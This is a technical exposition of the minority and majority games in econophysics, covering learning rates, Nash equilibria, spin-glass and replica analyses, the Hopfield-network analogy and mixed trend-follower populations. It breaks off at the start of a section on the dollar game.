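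Later simulations showed that this holds only approximately. Challet and Marsili found in *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* that above α_c both the volatility and H are lower with real histories than with random ones. When H is positive, some outcomes are more likely than others, so some histories recur more often. If buyers are usually the winning minority after 01, for instance, the new bit is usually 0 and the next history is 10 rather than 11. The agents effectively face fewer histories, which is like playing at a smaller α. Random strings would give the right results if each appeared as often as the corresponding real history, but finding those frequencies requires playing the real game first.

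In *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game*, Ho, Man and colleagues simulated up to 3,232 agents and found that real histories gave a higher volatility than random ones for α below about 0.2. The gap widened as the population grew. Until then, the two versions had appeared to agree below α_c. Real histories appear in a regular cycle that keeps bringing the strategies' scores back to a tie, so the agents keep switching together. Random histories have no such cycle, so the scores drift further apart and more agents stay with one strategy.

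These results also qualify the original finding that volatility depends only on α. The finding holds throughout the symmetric phase with random strings. With real histories, Ho and colleagues found that it fails below about α = 0.1, where volatility at a given α rises with the number of agents. The earlier simulations, with about 100 agents, were too small to reveal this.

Substituting random strings for real histories fails more clearly when the threshold for winning is not one half, as in the El Farol problem. In *Minority game with arbitrary cutoffs*, some runs with real histories settled into a state with unusually small fluctuations. This state disappeared with random strings.

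### The learning rate

Agents can choose each strategy with probability proportional to exp(β × score) instead of always playing the one with the highest score. When β is small, they react more gradually, because a strategy must build up a large lead in points before they play it much more often than the others. Physicists therefore call β the learning rate.

Marsili and Challet, in *Continuum time limit and stationary states of the Minority Game*, found that β does not affect the long-run volatility above α_c. Below α_c, the volatility rises with β, so optimising agents, for which β is infinite, do worst. Agents with a smaller β learn more slowly, so they spread their reactions over more rounds and are less likely to switch together. In most physical systems, by contrast, more randomness in each particle produces larger fluctuations overall. The benefit of slower learning takes time to appear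 because, according to Yeung and Zhang, the game needs on the order of N/β rounds to settle when β is small.

Adaptive play minimises H at any learning rate β, much as a physical system minimises its energy, so H does not depend on β in either phase. The value of α_c, however, can depend on how agents choose their strategies. De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, consider agents that play their highest-scoring strategy with a fixed probability, however large its lead. For these agents, more randomness lowers α_c and shrinks the unpredictable phase.

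### Other minority payoffs

In *The Minority Game with Variable Payoffs*, Li, VanDeemen and Savit replaced the original prize of one point per winner with one that depends on r, the minority's share of the population. In one version the winners divided a fixed sum, so each received an amount proportional to 1/r. Other versions used 1/r² or e^(−4r), which favour small minorities more strongly, or r² and e^(0.1r), which favour large ones. They also tried awarding 10 points when the minority was one particular size, such as 43 out of 101, and 1 point otherwise.

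The volatility curve stayed almost the same in all these games, with its minimum at the same α. This is surprising for the payoffs that favour small minorities, because the agents could have earned more by taking turns, with each losing most rounds and occasionally winning a large prize. But taking turns requires agents to accept losses now for later gains, and the scoring rule does not reward strategies for doing so.

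The curves differ only at very small α, where the original payoff of one point per win gives somewhat lower volatility. Under that payoff, two strategies are tied again after each pair of opposite outcomes, so the next split is nearly even. When prizes vary with the size of the minority, exact ties almost never occur, so the crowd swings from one side to the other without nearly even rounds in between.

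The payoffs did change how much the agents earned. When the prize favoured large minorities, average earnings were highest near α_c, where the minorities are largest. When the prize strongly favoured small minorities, average earnings were lowest near α_c, even though the agents split most evenly between the two sides there.

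## Why the minority game is frustrated and has many equilibria

A single round of the minority game has a vast number of nearly even splits in which no agent could gain by switching sides. Adaptive agents still fail to split as evenly as they could because of how they search for such splits with fixed strategies, and especially because they ignore their own effect on the outcome.

### The equilibria of a single round

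In a simplified game without histories or scores, each of N agents, with N odd, chooses to buy or sell. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing its own choice while the others keep theirs. The equilibrium is pure if every agent picks one action for certain, and mixed if at least one agent randomises.

Let R_i be the sum of all actions except agent i's, so that A = a_i + R_i. Since a_i² = 1, agent i's payoff in the minority game is

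−a_i A = −1 − a_i R_i

The agent therefore does best by opposing the sum of the others' actions, and is indifferent if that sum is zero. With four buyers and one seller, each buyer loses 3 points, and a buyer that switched would gain 1. With three buyers and two sellers, no agent can gain by switching. A seller would go from gaining 1 point to losing 3, and a buyer would still be in a majority of three and lose 1 point as before. In a pure equilibrium, the split is therefore as even as possible.

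These equilibria differ only in which (N−1)/2 agents form the smaller side and whether that side buys or sells. There are therefore 2·C(N, (N−1)/2) of them, where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k agents out of N.

| Agents N | Pure equilibria | Share of all possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 75% |
| 5 | 20 | 63% |
| 31 | 601,080,390 | 28% |
| 101 | about 4 × 10^29 | 16% |

Agents who toss coins would thus often reach an equilibrium split, but they would not stay there. Tossing a fair coin is itself an equilibrium when every agent does it, because R_i then averages zero and neither action is better than the other. Kets notes that it is the only equilibrium in which all agents behave alike. The group loses N points per round on average in this equilibrium, compared with one point in a pure equilibrium.

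The pure equilibria are better for the group but treat the agents unequally, and the rules do not determine who should be on the smaller side. Communication would help, but agents in the minority game cannot make agreements. Marsili, Challet and Zecchina, in *Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem*, imagine two agents who can, and who toss a coin to decide which of them buys and which sells. If everyone else randomises, this agreement raises each one's average payoff from −1 to 0, and neither has a reason to break it.

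Kets and Voorneveld (2007), in *Congestion, equilibrium and learning*, worked out all the mixed equilibria. In each one, all agents who randomise buy with the same probability. If only one agent randomises, it can buy with any probability, and the others must split evenly between always buying and always selling. An equilibrium cannot have exactly two randomising agents. It can have three or more if fewer than (N−1)/2 agents always buy and fewer than (N−1)/2 always sell. With five agents and linear payoffs, for example, one agent can always buy while the other four each buy with probability 1/3.

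With three agents, all the equilibria can be shown in a cube. Each axis is one agent's probability of buying, and the eight corners are the possible outcomes. Removing the two unanimous corners leaves six, and the edges between them form a ring. Every point on the ring is an equilibrium, because along each edge only one agent's probability changes while the other two agents stay on opposite sides. The only other equilibrium is at the centre of the cube, where each agent tosses a coin.

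Kets and Voorneveld proved that the equilibria with at most one randomising agent form a connected set for any odd N. A population can therefore move from any pure equilibrium to any other through a series of switches, none of which lowers the switching agent's payoff. They also found that standard learning rules lead to different equilibria. Under the replicator dynamic, where an action spreads if it earns more than average, play settles at equilibria with at most one randomising agent. Agents who give a best reply to recent play, and repeat their own latest action when indifferent, reach a pure equilibrium if they remember at least two rounds. The payoff alone therefore does not determine which equilibrium agents will reach, or whether it will be pure.

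### The majority game and the potential

In the majority game the payoff is 1 + a_i R_i, so an agent does best by matching the sign of the sum of the others' actions. If the population is divided, every agent on the smaller side gains by switching sides. The only pure equilibria are therefore all buying and all selling, however many agents there are.

With linear payoffs, both games have an exact potential. This is a single function of everyone's actions that changes, whenever one agent switches, by exactly the amount that the agent's own payoff changes. Suppose agent i switches from a_i to −a_i in the minority game. Its payoff changes from −1 − a_i R_i to −1 + a_i R_i, a gain of 2a_i R_i. Meanwhile

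A² = R_i² + 2a_i R_i + 1

falls by 4a_i R_i, so −A²/2 rises by 2a_i R_i, which is the agent's gain. The potential of the minority game is therefore −A²/2. In the majority game all the signs reverse, and the potential is +A²/2. Kets reaches the result for the minority game by a more general route. It is a congestion game, in which the payoff of an option depends only on how many agents choose it, and every finite congestion game has an exact potential.

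If agents revise their actions one at a time, and only when they gain, the potential rises with every switch. Play therefore never returns to an earlier state and must eventually stop at a pure equilibrium. In a minority game with five agents who all start as buyers, A would go from +5 to +3 to +1 and stay there. But if all five reacted to the same result at once, A would jump from +5 to −5 and back. Agents in the repeated game revise together, so the single-round potential does not guarantee that they settle down.

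### Two meanings of frustration

Multiplying out A² shows how each pair of agents contributes to the potential:

A² = N + 2 × (the sum of a_i a_j over all pairs)

The product a_i a_j is −1 if agents i and j differ and +1 if they agree, so each pair that differs raises the potential of the minority game. With only two actions, three agents cannot all differ, because if one buys and another sells, the third must agree with one of them. Among 101 agents, at most 2,550 of the 5,050 pairs can differ.

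Physicists call a system frustrated if no arrangement can satisfy all its interactions at once. The usual example is a triangle of magnets in which each pair tends to point in opposite directions. The triangle has six best arrangements, which correspond to the six pure equilibria of the three-agent minority game. The majority game is not frustrated, because all pairs can agree at the same time.

Challet, Marsili and Zhang use the term "frustration" differently in *Minority Games and stylized facts*. They argue that competition causes only "psychological" frustration, since not everyone can win. They attribute physical frustration to the agents' memory, because agents face more than one possible history and cannot find the best behaviour for all of them at once. For example, suppose two agents have a memory of one round. The first always buys, and the second holds the tables 01 and 10. With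 01, the second agent differs from the first after a 0 but agrees with it after a 1, and with 10 it does the reverse, so neither table balances the pair after both histories.

The disagreement matters because the single-round game is frustrated by the pair-counting definition, yet easy to solve. Some pairs of agents must choose the same side, which leaves many equally good outcomes. But every pure equilibrium has the lowest possible A², and agents who improve one at a time always reach such an equilibrium. Histories and fixed strategy tables make the game harder, because a group can then reach a state that no single agent can improve, although much better states exist. Whether agents face this difficulty depends on how they score their strategies.

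### A fixed part and a switchable part

In the repeated game, consider agents with two strategies each, the case that physicists have solved most fully. An agent's action is fixed after the histories on which its two strategies agree, and depends on the strategy in use after the others. Its action after history μ is therefore

a_i = ω_i^μ + s_i ξ_i^μ

where s_i is +1 if the agent uses its first strategy and −1 if it uses its second. The fixed part ω_i^μ is half the sum of the two prescribed actions, and the switchable part ξ_i^μ is half their difference. For an agent with the strategies 0110 and 0011, they are:

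| History μ | First strategy | Second strategy | Fixed part ω | Switchable part ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 01 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| 11 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Let x_i be the average of s_i. It is +1 or −1 for an agent that always uses the same strategy, and 0 for one that uses both equally. If Ω^μ is the sum of all the fixed parts, the average imbalance after history μ is

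⟨A|μ⟩ = Ω^μ + Σ_i ξ_i^μ x_i

and the predictability H is the average of its square over the 2^m histories. Since the strategies never change, the agents can influence H only through the averages x_i.

### Why slow learners minimise predictability

Let y_i be half the difference between the virtual scores of agent i's two strategies. In each round, the minority payoff changes y_i by −ξ_i^μ A(t). If the agent learns slowly, x_i barely moves while every history occurs many times. The changes in y_i then add up to a steady drift, which per round is

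−(1/2^m) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ⟨A|μ⟩

This is −1/2 times the derivative of H with respect to x_i. If an agent chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(β × score), then x_i = tanh(β y_i), so x_i moves in the same direction as y_i. Each agent's learning therefore moves x_i in the direction that lowers H, and H falls until no agent can lower it further.

H behaves like an energy because each agent shifts towards the strategy that has done better against the average imbalance, which reduces that imbalance. This happens even though no agent has an interest in making the game unpredictable. The agents' combined losses equal the volatility, not H, so they need not fall to their minimum.

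This derivation assumes that agents ignore their own impact, that histories occur equally often, and that learning is slow. Marsili and Challet calculated how slow it must be in *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets*. With linear payoffs, the steady state below the critical point is stable only if β is less than about 4/N when α is close to zero, and less than about 7/N near α_c. For 101 agents, these limits are about 0.04 and 0.07. Agents that learn faster overshoot, which produces the alternating outcomes and high volatility described earlier. Above α_c there is no such limit.

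### Frozen and switching agents

If the drift of the score gap y_i does not average out to zero in the long run, the gap grows without limit and the agent ends up always using the same strategy. Physicists call such an agent frozen. If the drift does average out to zero, the gap stays finite and the agent keeps switching strategies.

So many agents switch strategies because they neglect their own impact. Two random strategies disagree after about half of the histories, and an unused strategy gets 2 extra points each time they disagree, or about 1 extra point per round on average. If an agent uses a strategy for a fraction f of the rounds, the strategy's average virtual gain therefore exceeds its real gain by 1 − f. *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* gives the same result for any number of strategies.

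Suppose an agent's better strategy really earns −0.2 points per round when used, and its worse one −0.6. Each strategy's virtual score gains an extra point for every round it goes unused, so the two scores grow at the same rate if the agent uses the better strategy 70% of the time (−0.2 + 0.3 = −0.6 + 0.7). The agent then earns −0.32 on average, although it could earn −0.2 by always using the better strategy. It freezes only if the real gains differ by more than 1 point per round, because then the better strategy's virtual score stays ahead even when the agent uses nothing else.

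The share of frozen agents grows as α falls towards α_c. A formula in *Colored minority games*, by Marsili and Piai, gives about 8% for α = 4, 43% for α = 1 and 66% at α_c. Just below α_c, the share drops to zero if all scores start equal. The average imbalance after every history is then zero, so no strategy has a lasting advantage over another and no score gap keeps growing.

### One minimum above α_c, many below

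Whether H can reach zero depends mostly on the number of equations and unknowns. H = 0 requires the average imbalance to vanish after each of the 2^m histories, which gives 2^m equations. The unknowns are the averages x_i of the agents that still switch, because a frozen agent's x_i is fixed at +1 or −1. If too few agents switch, there are too few unknowns to satisfy all the equations. The transition occurs where the two numbers are equal, which means the share of switching agents equals α. This is why 34% of agents switch and 66% are frozen at the critical point.

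Finding the exact value of α_c requires knowing the minimum of H for a typical random draw of strategies. Challet, Marsili and Zecchina, in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents*, calculated it with the replica method, which physicists developed for spin glasses, magnets with random interactions between their atoms. The method starts from Z, the sum of exp(−bH) over all possible values of the x_i. When b is very large, the lowest H dominates this sum, so −(ln Z)/b gives the minimum. The average of ln Z over all draws of strategies is hard to calculate directly, so the replica method averages Z^n, which is equivalent to studying n copies of the same game. It then recovers the average of ln Z because (Z^n − 1)/n approaches ln Z as n goes to zero.

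The calculation is manageable for H because H is an average of squares. As a function of the x_i, it is shaped like a bowl, without separate valleys, so the calculation can treat all the copies alike. For very large N, the result is the value of 0.3374 given earlier.

Above α_c, the bowl has a single lowest point, where H is still positive. Agents reach it whatever their starting scores and learning rate. Below α_c, the bottom of the bowl is flat because many combinations of the x_i give H = 0. Agents can move from one combination to another without making any outcome predictable, and the point where they stop depends on their starting scores.

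The points on the flat bottom are all equally unpredictable to someone who sees only the history, but they have different volatilities. For slow learners below α_c, the volatility is about (1 − Q)/2, where Q is the average of x_i². At small α, agents that start with equal scores use both strategies almost equally, so Q is near 0 and the volatility is near 1/2. Agents that start with a strong preference for one strategy mostly keep to it, which brings Q close to 1 and the volatility close to 0.

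### What changes when agents allow for their own impact

Agents could correct their score for an unused strategy by subtracting their actual action from A(t), adding the action that the strategy prescribed, and calculating the payoff from the result. Marsili and colleagues call agents who do this sophisticated, and those who do not naive. The parameter η is the fraction of the error that an agent corrects, from 0 for naive agents to 1 for sophisticated agents.

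De Martino and Marsili, in *Replica symmetry breaking in the minority game*, give the function that such agents minimise as

H_η = H + η Σ_i d_i (1 − x_i²)

where d_i is the share of histories after which agent i's strategies disagree. For η = 0 this is H. For η = 1 it is σ², the variance of the imbalance, because the added term is the variance that agents create by switching independently of one another. Sophisticated agents therefore minimise their total losses, although each of them still pursues only its own gain.

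The correction also removes the agents' reason to switch strategies. H contains the term d_i x_i², which the added term cancels when η = 1. The variance is then linear in each x_i, so it is lowest at x_i = +1 or −1. Every agent freezes on one strategy, which is its best reply to the others. This is a pure Nash equilibrium of the game in which each agent may choose only between its own two strategies.

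De Martino and Marsili calculated that the average number of such equilibria grows exponentially with N, at a rate that approaches that of 2^N as α goes to zero. They checked this by enumerating every combination of strategies for up to 20 agents. If agents could use any table, the number would be larger still, because they could combine any pure equilibrium after one history with any pure equilibrium after another. Five agents with a memory of two rounds would have 20⁴ = 160,000 pure equilibria.

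With only two tables per agent, the equilibria are no longer equally good. Whether two agents should use strategies with the same number or with different numbers depends on the average of ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ over all histories, which is positive for some pairs and negative for others. These random interactions conflict with one another, as they do in a spin glass. Naive agents can compromise by switching between strategies, so the function they minimise is shaped like a smooth bowl. Sophisticated agents settle on one strategy each, and the function they minimise has many separate valleys of different depths, so they can get stuck in one that is not the deepest. In the replica calculation, the copies may now lie in different valleys, which physicists call replica symmetry breaking, so treating them all alike gives only an approximation.

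Tyagi, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Spin Glass Mapping of the Parallel Minority Game*, found the same structure in a game with many locations, where each agent can choose between only two. Finding the most even distribution of agents across the locations is equivalent to finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass.

Even a mediocre equilibrium is much better for the group than naive play. For large N, the replica approximation gives a lower bound on equilibrium volatility of [1 − 1/√(πα)]² for α above 1/π and zero otherwise. At α = 1 the bound is 0.19, and in simulations by Marsili and colleagues, typical equilibria come close to it. Naive agents at the same α have a volatility of about 0.35, according to the formulas of Marsili and Piai. These figures assume random histories. With real histories, sophisticated agents do better still. Once all of them are frozen, play is deterministic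 and cycles through only about √(2^m) histories, so the group has far fewer histories to balance and its volatility per agent approaches zero as N grows.

Extra strategies also have opposite effects on the two kinds of agents. Sophisticated agents use them to split more evenly. A single naive agent would benefit from having more, since they would help it exploit whatever is predictable. But if all naive agents get more, the game enters the unpredictable phase, where volatility rises towards the coin-toss level if the agents learn slowly. Marsili and colleagues compare this to the tragedy of the commons.

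### Why such a small impact matters

If 10,001 agents split about as evenly as coin tossers would, the typical imbalance is about 100, so one agent's action makes up about 1% of it. That share seems small enough to ignore, and economists often assume for this reason that traders take the price as given.

The error matters because it has the same sign after every history. An agent judges a strategy by its average payoff over all histories, of which there are about 10,000 if α = 1. The other agents' actions contribute about 100 to the payoff after each history, but with random signs, so their average contribution is only about 100/√10,000 = 1. The agent's own action lowers the payoff of the strategy in use by 1 after every history, so its average effect is also 1 in size. The two effects are therefore equally important when the agent compares its strategies. Adding more agents at a given α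 does not make the error less important, because the number of histories grows with N and both averages stay the same size.

A full correction requires each agent to know the size of the imbalance, not just which side won. Marsili and colleagues propose a simpler rule that gives the strategy in use a bonus of η points per round. In the long run this has nearly the same effect as the full correction, because it offsets the average advantage of the unused strategies. They also show that, if the others' behaviour stays the same, an agent's average payoff never falls as its own η rises from 0 to 1. With a bonus above 1, the agent still settles on one strategy, but it may be the wrong one.

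Below α_c, even a tiny bonus greatly reduces the volatility. Marsili and Challet simulated 101 agents with 8 possible histories, so α was about 0.08. For optimising agents, the volatility fell more than a hundredfold as η rose from just below zero to just above it. With 64 histories, which put α above α_c, the volatility changed only gradually.

The difference arises because the bowl has a flat bottom below α_c. H is zero everywhere along it, so naive agents can move freely. Any positive η penalizes switching between strategies, and since moving along the bottom doesn't change H, even the smallest penalty leads most agents to use only one strategy. Above α_c the bowl has a single lowest point, and a small η shifts it only slightly.

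## How the majority game locks in a common choice

In the majority game, a strategy gains points when it puts agents on the larger side. Agents then use it more often, which makes that side even larger. Without a signal, this feedback brings the whole population onto one side. With many possible signals, large-scale agreement is much harder to reach.

### A population without a signal

If there is no signal, an agent only has to compare buying with selling. In the version that *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* describes, each agent keeps a score Δ for the lead of buying over selling. It buys with a probability proportional to e^Δ and sells with a probability proportional to e^(−Δ). After each round it adds ΓA(t)/N to the score, where Γ is the learning rate. Agents that start with equal scores keep equal scores, because they all observe the same imbalance.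 Their average action is tanh Δ, so in a large population

Δ(t+1) ≈ Δ(t) + Γ tanh Δ(t)

In the majority game, any lead tends to grow, whereas the minority game has a minus sign instead of the plus, which pushes Δ back towards zero. Suppose 101 agents toss coins in the first round and 56 buy, so A = +11. With Γ = 0.5, Δ becomes about 0.05. Chance can still reverse such a small lead, but on average it grows by half in each of the next few rounds. By the time Δ reaches 2, about 98% of the agents buy. After that, Δ rises by nearly Γ per round, and soon everyone buys every time.

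The imbalance therefore settles at +N or −N, the two pure equilibria of a single round, and chance in the early rounds decides which. The learning rate affects only how quickly this happens. Because the lead in score keeps growing, the choice becomes harder to undo. After 1,000 rounds of agreement, leveling the scores would take roughly 1,000 rounds of equally large imbalances in the opposite direction.

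In the majority game, the imbalance A(t) can be as large as possible yet never change, which makes its variance zero. For this game, σ² therefore stands for the average of A(t)² instead of the variance. Without a signal, σ²/N equals N, compared with 1 when agents choose by coin toss.

*Best response dynamics on random graphs* (2020) describes a similar tendency towards large unanimous groups among agents who respond only to their neighbours in a network.

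### From the lowest H to the highest

Kozłowski and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of the majority game*, solved the version of the game in which agents see a shared signal and have two strategies each. The signal is random rather than a record of real outcomes.

In the minority game, slow learning moves each agent's average strategy choice x_i in the direction that lowers the predictability H. The majority payoff has the opposite sign, so learning raises H instead. H is bowl-shaped, so its lowest point can be anywhere in the range of the x_i, but its highest points are at the corners, where every x_i is +1 or −1. Every agent therefore freezes on one strategy.

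Once all agents have frozen, each signal always produces the same imbalance. An observer who has seen each signal once can therefore predict every outcome, and σ² equals H. Many of the 2^N corners are local peaks, where no small change in the x_i raises H. Which peak the agents reach depends on their starting scores.

### The Hopfield network

Physicists already knew this landscape, turned upside down, from a model of memory that John Hopfield published in 1982. In a Hopfield network, every node has the value +1 or −1 and is connected to every other node. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) explains how the network can restore a damaged picture whose pixels are the nodes. The network's energy depends on the values of all the nodes. Storing a picture means adjusting the connections so that the picture has low energy. To recall it,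 the network starts from a damaged copy and goes through the nodes one at a time, changing a value whenever this lowers the energy. Hopfield compared this to a ball rolling into the nearest valley.

The formulas are short. If v_i is the value of node i and ξ_i^μ is its value in stored pattern μ, *Sparse Representations, Inference and Learning* (2023) gives the connections and the energy as

J_ij = (1/N) Σ_μ ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ

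E = −½ Σ J_ij v_i v_j

Each node takes the sign of Σ_j J_ij v_j, the combined influence of the other nodes. Suppose five nodes store the single pattern + + − + −, and the network starts from + + + + −, with the third node wrong. The connection between two nodes is +1/5 if they have the same value in the pattern and −1/5 if they differ. Each of the other four nodes contributes −1/5 to the third node's sum. The total is −4/5, so the third node changes to −1, which restores the stored pattern.

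In the majority game, the pairwise part of −H/2 has the same form as this energy. The average of ξ_i^μ ξ_j^μ over all signals, which made the minority game frustrated for agents who correct for their own impact, takes the place of the connection J_ij. The two models correspond as follows:

| Hopfield network | Majority game |
|---|---|
| Node | Agent |
| Value of the node | Which of its two strategies the agent uses |
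| Stored pattern | The strategy that makes each agent buy after a given signal |
| Similarity to the pattern | Imbalance after that signal |
| Recall of the pattern | A large share of agents acting alike after that signal |

The random draw of strategies creates the patterns in the game. The correspondence is exact, apart from a scale factor, when each agent's two strategies always prescribe opposite actions. If an agent's strategies agree after some signals, its action after those signals is fixed and adds a random influence on the other agents.

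A Hopfield network can store only a limited number of patterns, because each one disturbs the others. According to *Prototype Analysis in Hopfield Networks with Hebbian Learning* (2024), the stored patterns are the deepest energy valleys up to about 0.05 patterns per node. Between 0.05 and about 0.138, they are still valleys, but there may be deeper ones that resemble none of the stored patterns. *Inertial Asynchronous Computation* (2026) describes how recall breaks down abruptly beyond this upper limit, which it estimates slightly higher, at 0.144.

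### When agents agree and when they do not

Kozłowski and Marsili found the same two regimes in the majority game. In the first, the retrieval phase, agents can settle into a state where a fixed share of the population agrees after one signal. The imbalance is proportional to N after that signal but only of order √N after all the others. In the second, the spin-glass phase, the imbalance is of order √N after every signal.

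Large agreement requires many agents per signal, because a strategy that joins the crowd after one signal may oppose it after another. The more signals there are, the less an agent's choice of strategy depends on any one of them.

Agreement also requires each agent's two strategies to be sufficiently different. Let g be the share of signals after which they prescribe the same action. After any one signal, a share g of the population cannot switch sides, and these agents split about evenly between buying and selling. The imbalance can therefore be at most about (1 − g)N. Kozłowski and Marsili's equation for the boundary between the two regimes gives the following limits:

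| Share of signals on which an agent's strategies agree, g | Largest α that allows agreement | Agents needed per signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (opposite strategies) | 0.138 | about 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.081 | about 12 |
| 0.25 | 0.029 | about 34 |
| 0.5 (independent strategies) | 0.0013 | about 790 |
| Above 2/3 | None | – |

The usual random draw corresponds to g = 0.5, which makes the condition very strict. A memory of five rounds gives 32 possible signals, so agreement would require about 25,000 agents. Even then, only about three quarters of the agents could be on the same side.

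Finally, the agents must start with a large enough bias towards agreeing after one signal. In simulations with α = 0.05 and g = 0.1, partial initial agreement was enough, and the agents then reached full agreement as they played. Similarly, a Hopfield network recalls a pattern only if it starts close enough to that pattern, within what *Capacity of the Hopfield-Hebbian dynamics with correlated patterns* (2026) calls the pattern's basin of attraction. In the game without a signal, chance could provide this bias because no other signals competed with it.

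Kozłowski and Marsili interpret the signals more broadly, as different objects or places that agents make decisions about. Agreement could then describe a fashion, or large investments in one arbitrarily chosen location. The required bias would explain why that location attracts investment when others are equally suitable.

In the regime without large agreement, the volatility is still higher than for coin tossing. For independent strategies, the replica method gives approximately

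σ²/N = [1 + 1/√(πα)]²

This formula is the bound for equilibria of the minority game, but with the minus sign changed to a plus. At α = 1 it gives about 2.4, compared with 0.35 for naive agents in the minority game. At α = 0.34, where the minority game is least volatile, it gives about 3.9. The formula describes the highest peaks of H, which agents may not reach, but Kozłowski and Marsili's simulations broadly support the overall picture.

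These results assume random signals. Real histories should make agreement easier, because the agents' choices can recreate the history they are responding to. For example, if most agents buy after 11, the next history is 11 again. The agents then keep seeing the same signal, which is much like having no signal.

### Why own impact matters less

In the minority game, many agents keep switching strategies if they ignore their own impact on the outcome, and all of them freeze if they account for it. In the majority game, all agents freeze in both cases. Accounting for impact adds a term to the function that agents optimise, but that term is the same at every corner, so it changes neither the order of the peaks nor the calculated boundary between the two regimes.

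The correction does change how easily agents get stuck with a poor choice. A naive agent underrates its unused strategy, by about 1 point per round if its two strategies are independent. Suppose its current strategy earns 2 points per round and the unused one would earn 2.6. The unused strategy's virtual score rises by only 1.6 per round, so the agent never switches.

To write this as a condition, let h_i be the average over all signals of ξ_i^μ times the sum of the other agents' actions. Agent i keeps its strategy if

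x_i h_i + (1 − η)d_i > 0

where d_i is the share of signals on which its strategies disagree and η is the fraction of the error that it corrects. With η = 1, the agent must be using its best reply to the others, so every stationary state is a Nash equilibrium. A smaller η makes the condition easier to satisfy. All Nash equilibria therefore remain stationary for naive agents, but naive agents can also freeze in states that are not equilibria. The highest peak of H is always a Nash equilibrium.

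The number of these additional states grows with α. When there are many signals per agent, the other agents' influences on h_i largely cancel, and the bonus (1 − η)d_i outweighs what remains. For very large α, almost any combination of strategies is stationary unless agents fully correct the error.

Kozłowski and Marsili saw the effect in simulations with α = 1 and g = 0.1, where large agreement does not normally form. They started the agents with the greatest possible agreement after one signal. This agreement lasted among naive agents, but among agents with η = 1 it disappeared as the population grew. Agents that neglect their own impact can therefore preserve an existing crowd even where a small initial bias would not grow into one.

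### Minority and majority players in one market

Modellers often use majority players to represent trend followers and minority players to represent fundamentalists, traders who expect prices to return to an underlying value. Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, studied populations containing both. Challet and Galla, in *Price return auto-correlation and predictability in agent-based models of financial markets*, analysed the case without a signal. Let f be the share of majority players.

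Suppose 71 of 101 agents are majority players and 30 are minority players. If all the majority players buy and all the minority players sell, the imbalance is +41. Every agent then gains 41 points, because each is on the side it prefers. No agent can do better by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and the price rises by the same amount in every round.

If the numbers are reversed, the same actions produce an imbalance of −41 and everyone loses, because the 71 minority players are on the larger side and the 30 majority players are on the smaller one. If the learning rate Γ is below 2/(1 − 2f), the agents keep choosing each side with probability close to one half, and successive imbalances are uncorrelated. If Γ is higher, they overreact and the imbalance changes sign every round.

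Marsili concluded that expectations are self-fulfilling in both kinds of game. Trend followers (majority players) expect price moves to continue, and when they are the larger group, the average of A(t)A(t+1) is positive. Fundamentalists (minority players) expect price moves to reverse, and when they are the larger group, the average can become negative. The sign shows which group is larger only if agents learn quickly enough. In a simulation of 10,000 agents with Γ = 2.5, which *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents* reproduces, the average was positive when majority players made up more than half of the population, close to zero when minority players made up between 50% and 90%, and negative only when they exceeded 90%.

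The test is less useful when agents respond to random signals. Challet and Galla found almost no correlation between successive price changes for any mix of players, because successive signals are unrelated. A correlation appeared when they compared price changes at successive occurrences of the same signal. It was about −0.5 for minority players alone in the predictable phase. A market can therefore look unpredictable overall even though its response to each signal follows a pattern.

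### The threshold at one half

De Martino, Giardina and Mosetti solved the mixed game with random signals and two strategies per agent in *Statistical mechanics of the mixed majority-minority game with random external information*. Majority players raise H and minority players lower it, so in the steady state H is at a maximum with respect to the majority players' choices and at a minimum with respect to the minority players' choices.

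As long as trend followers are in the minority, the game behaves much like an ordinary minority game, but its unpredictable phase shrinks as their share f grows. The critical value of α falls from 0.34 without trend followers to about 0.08 when they are a quarter of the population. Eliminating predictability then takes about 12 agents per signal instead of 3. At f = 1/2, the critical value reaches zero.

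When more than half of the agents are trend followers, the outcome is predictable at every α, and the states with low volatility disappear. The volatility then rises steadily as α falls. De Martino and colleagues' formulas give these approximate values when there are as many signals as agents:

| Share of trend followers, f | Predictability H/N | Volatility σ²/N |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
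| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| 0.75 | 1.61 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 2.45 | 2.45 |

The gap between the two columns narrows because trend followers freeze, which makes a growing part of the volatility predictable. At this α, the values change smoothly with f. The threshold at one half appears at small α, where H can vanish only if fewer than half of the agents are trend followers.

De Martino and colleagues left out the possibility of many agents making the same choice after a particular signal. Their formulas still matched the average volatility and predictability in simulations. They expect such agreement to matter more for brief events such as bubbles, when a signal could set off a rush of buying.

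Real traders may also change type. In *Generalized minority games with adaptive trend-followers and contrarians*, all agents follow trends when price moves are small and oppose them when moves are large. The payoff for an action a_i is a_i(A − εA³), where A is the imbalance in units of √N, so joining the crowd earns a positive payoff only while the imbalance is smaller than 1/√ε. At large α, the game changes from majority-like to minority-like behaviour at ε ≈ 0.37. At small α and sufficiently large ε, both kinds of behaviour occur in the same run. The imbalance mostly fluctuates irregularly, but occasionally a trend forms, lasts an unpredictable number of rounds and dies out. When the signal is the real history, play concentrates on a single history during the phases that trend followers dominate.

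In all these games, trend followers earn points from the price move their own orders help cause. De Martino and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest delaying the payoff by one round, as in the dollar game.

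## How the dollar game produces bubbles and who pays for them

Agents in the dollar game can still profit from a trend that their own orders create, even though the payoff is delayed by one round, because an order gains if later orders go in the same direction. If nothing limits how much agents can buy or sell, the price moves further and further in one direction. Andersen and Sornette showed this in simulations, then added limits and measured whether the agents or the market maker profited.

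### Why a high minority score can accompany trading losses

In Andersen and Sornette's minority game, the best-scoring agent did badly when measured by wealth, while the worst-scoring one did fairly well. Each agent was always either long (owning one unit) or short (owing one).

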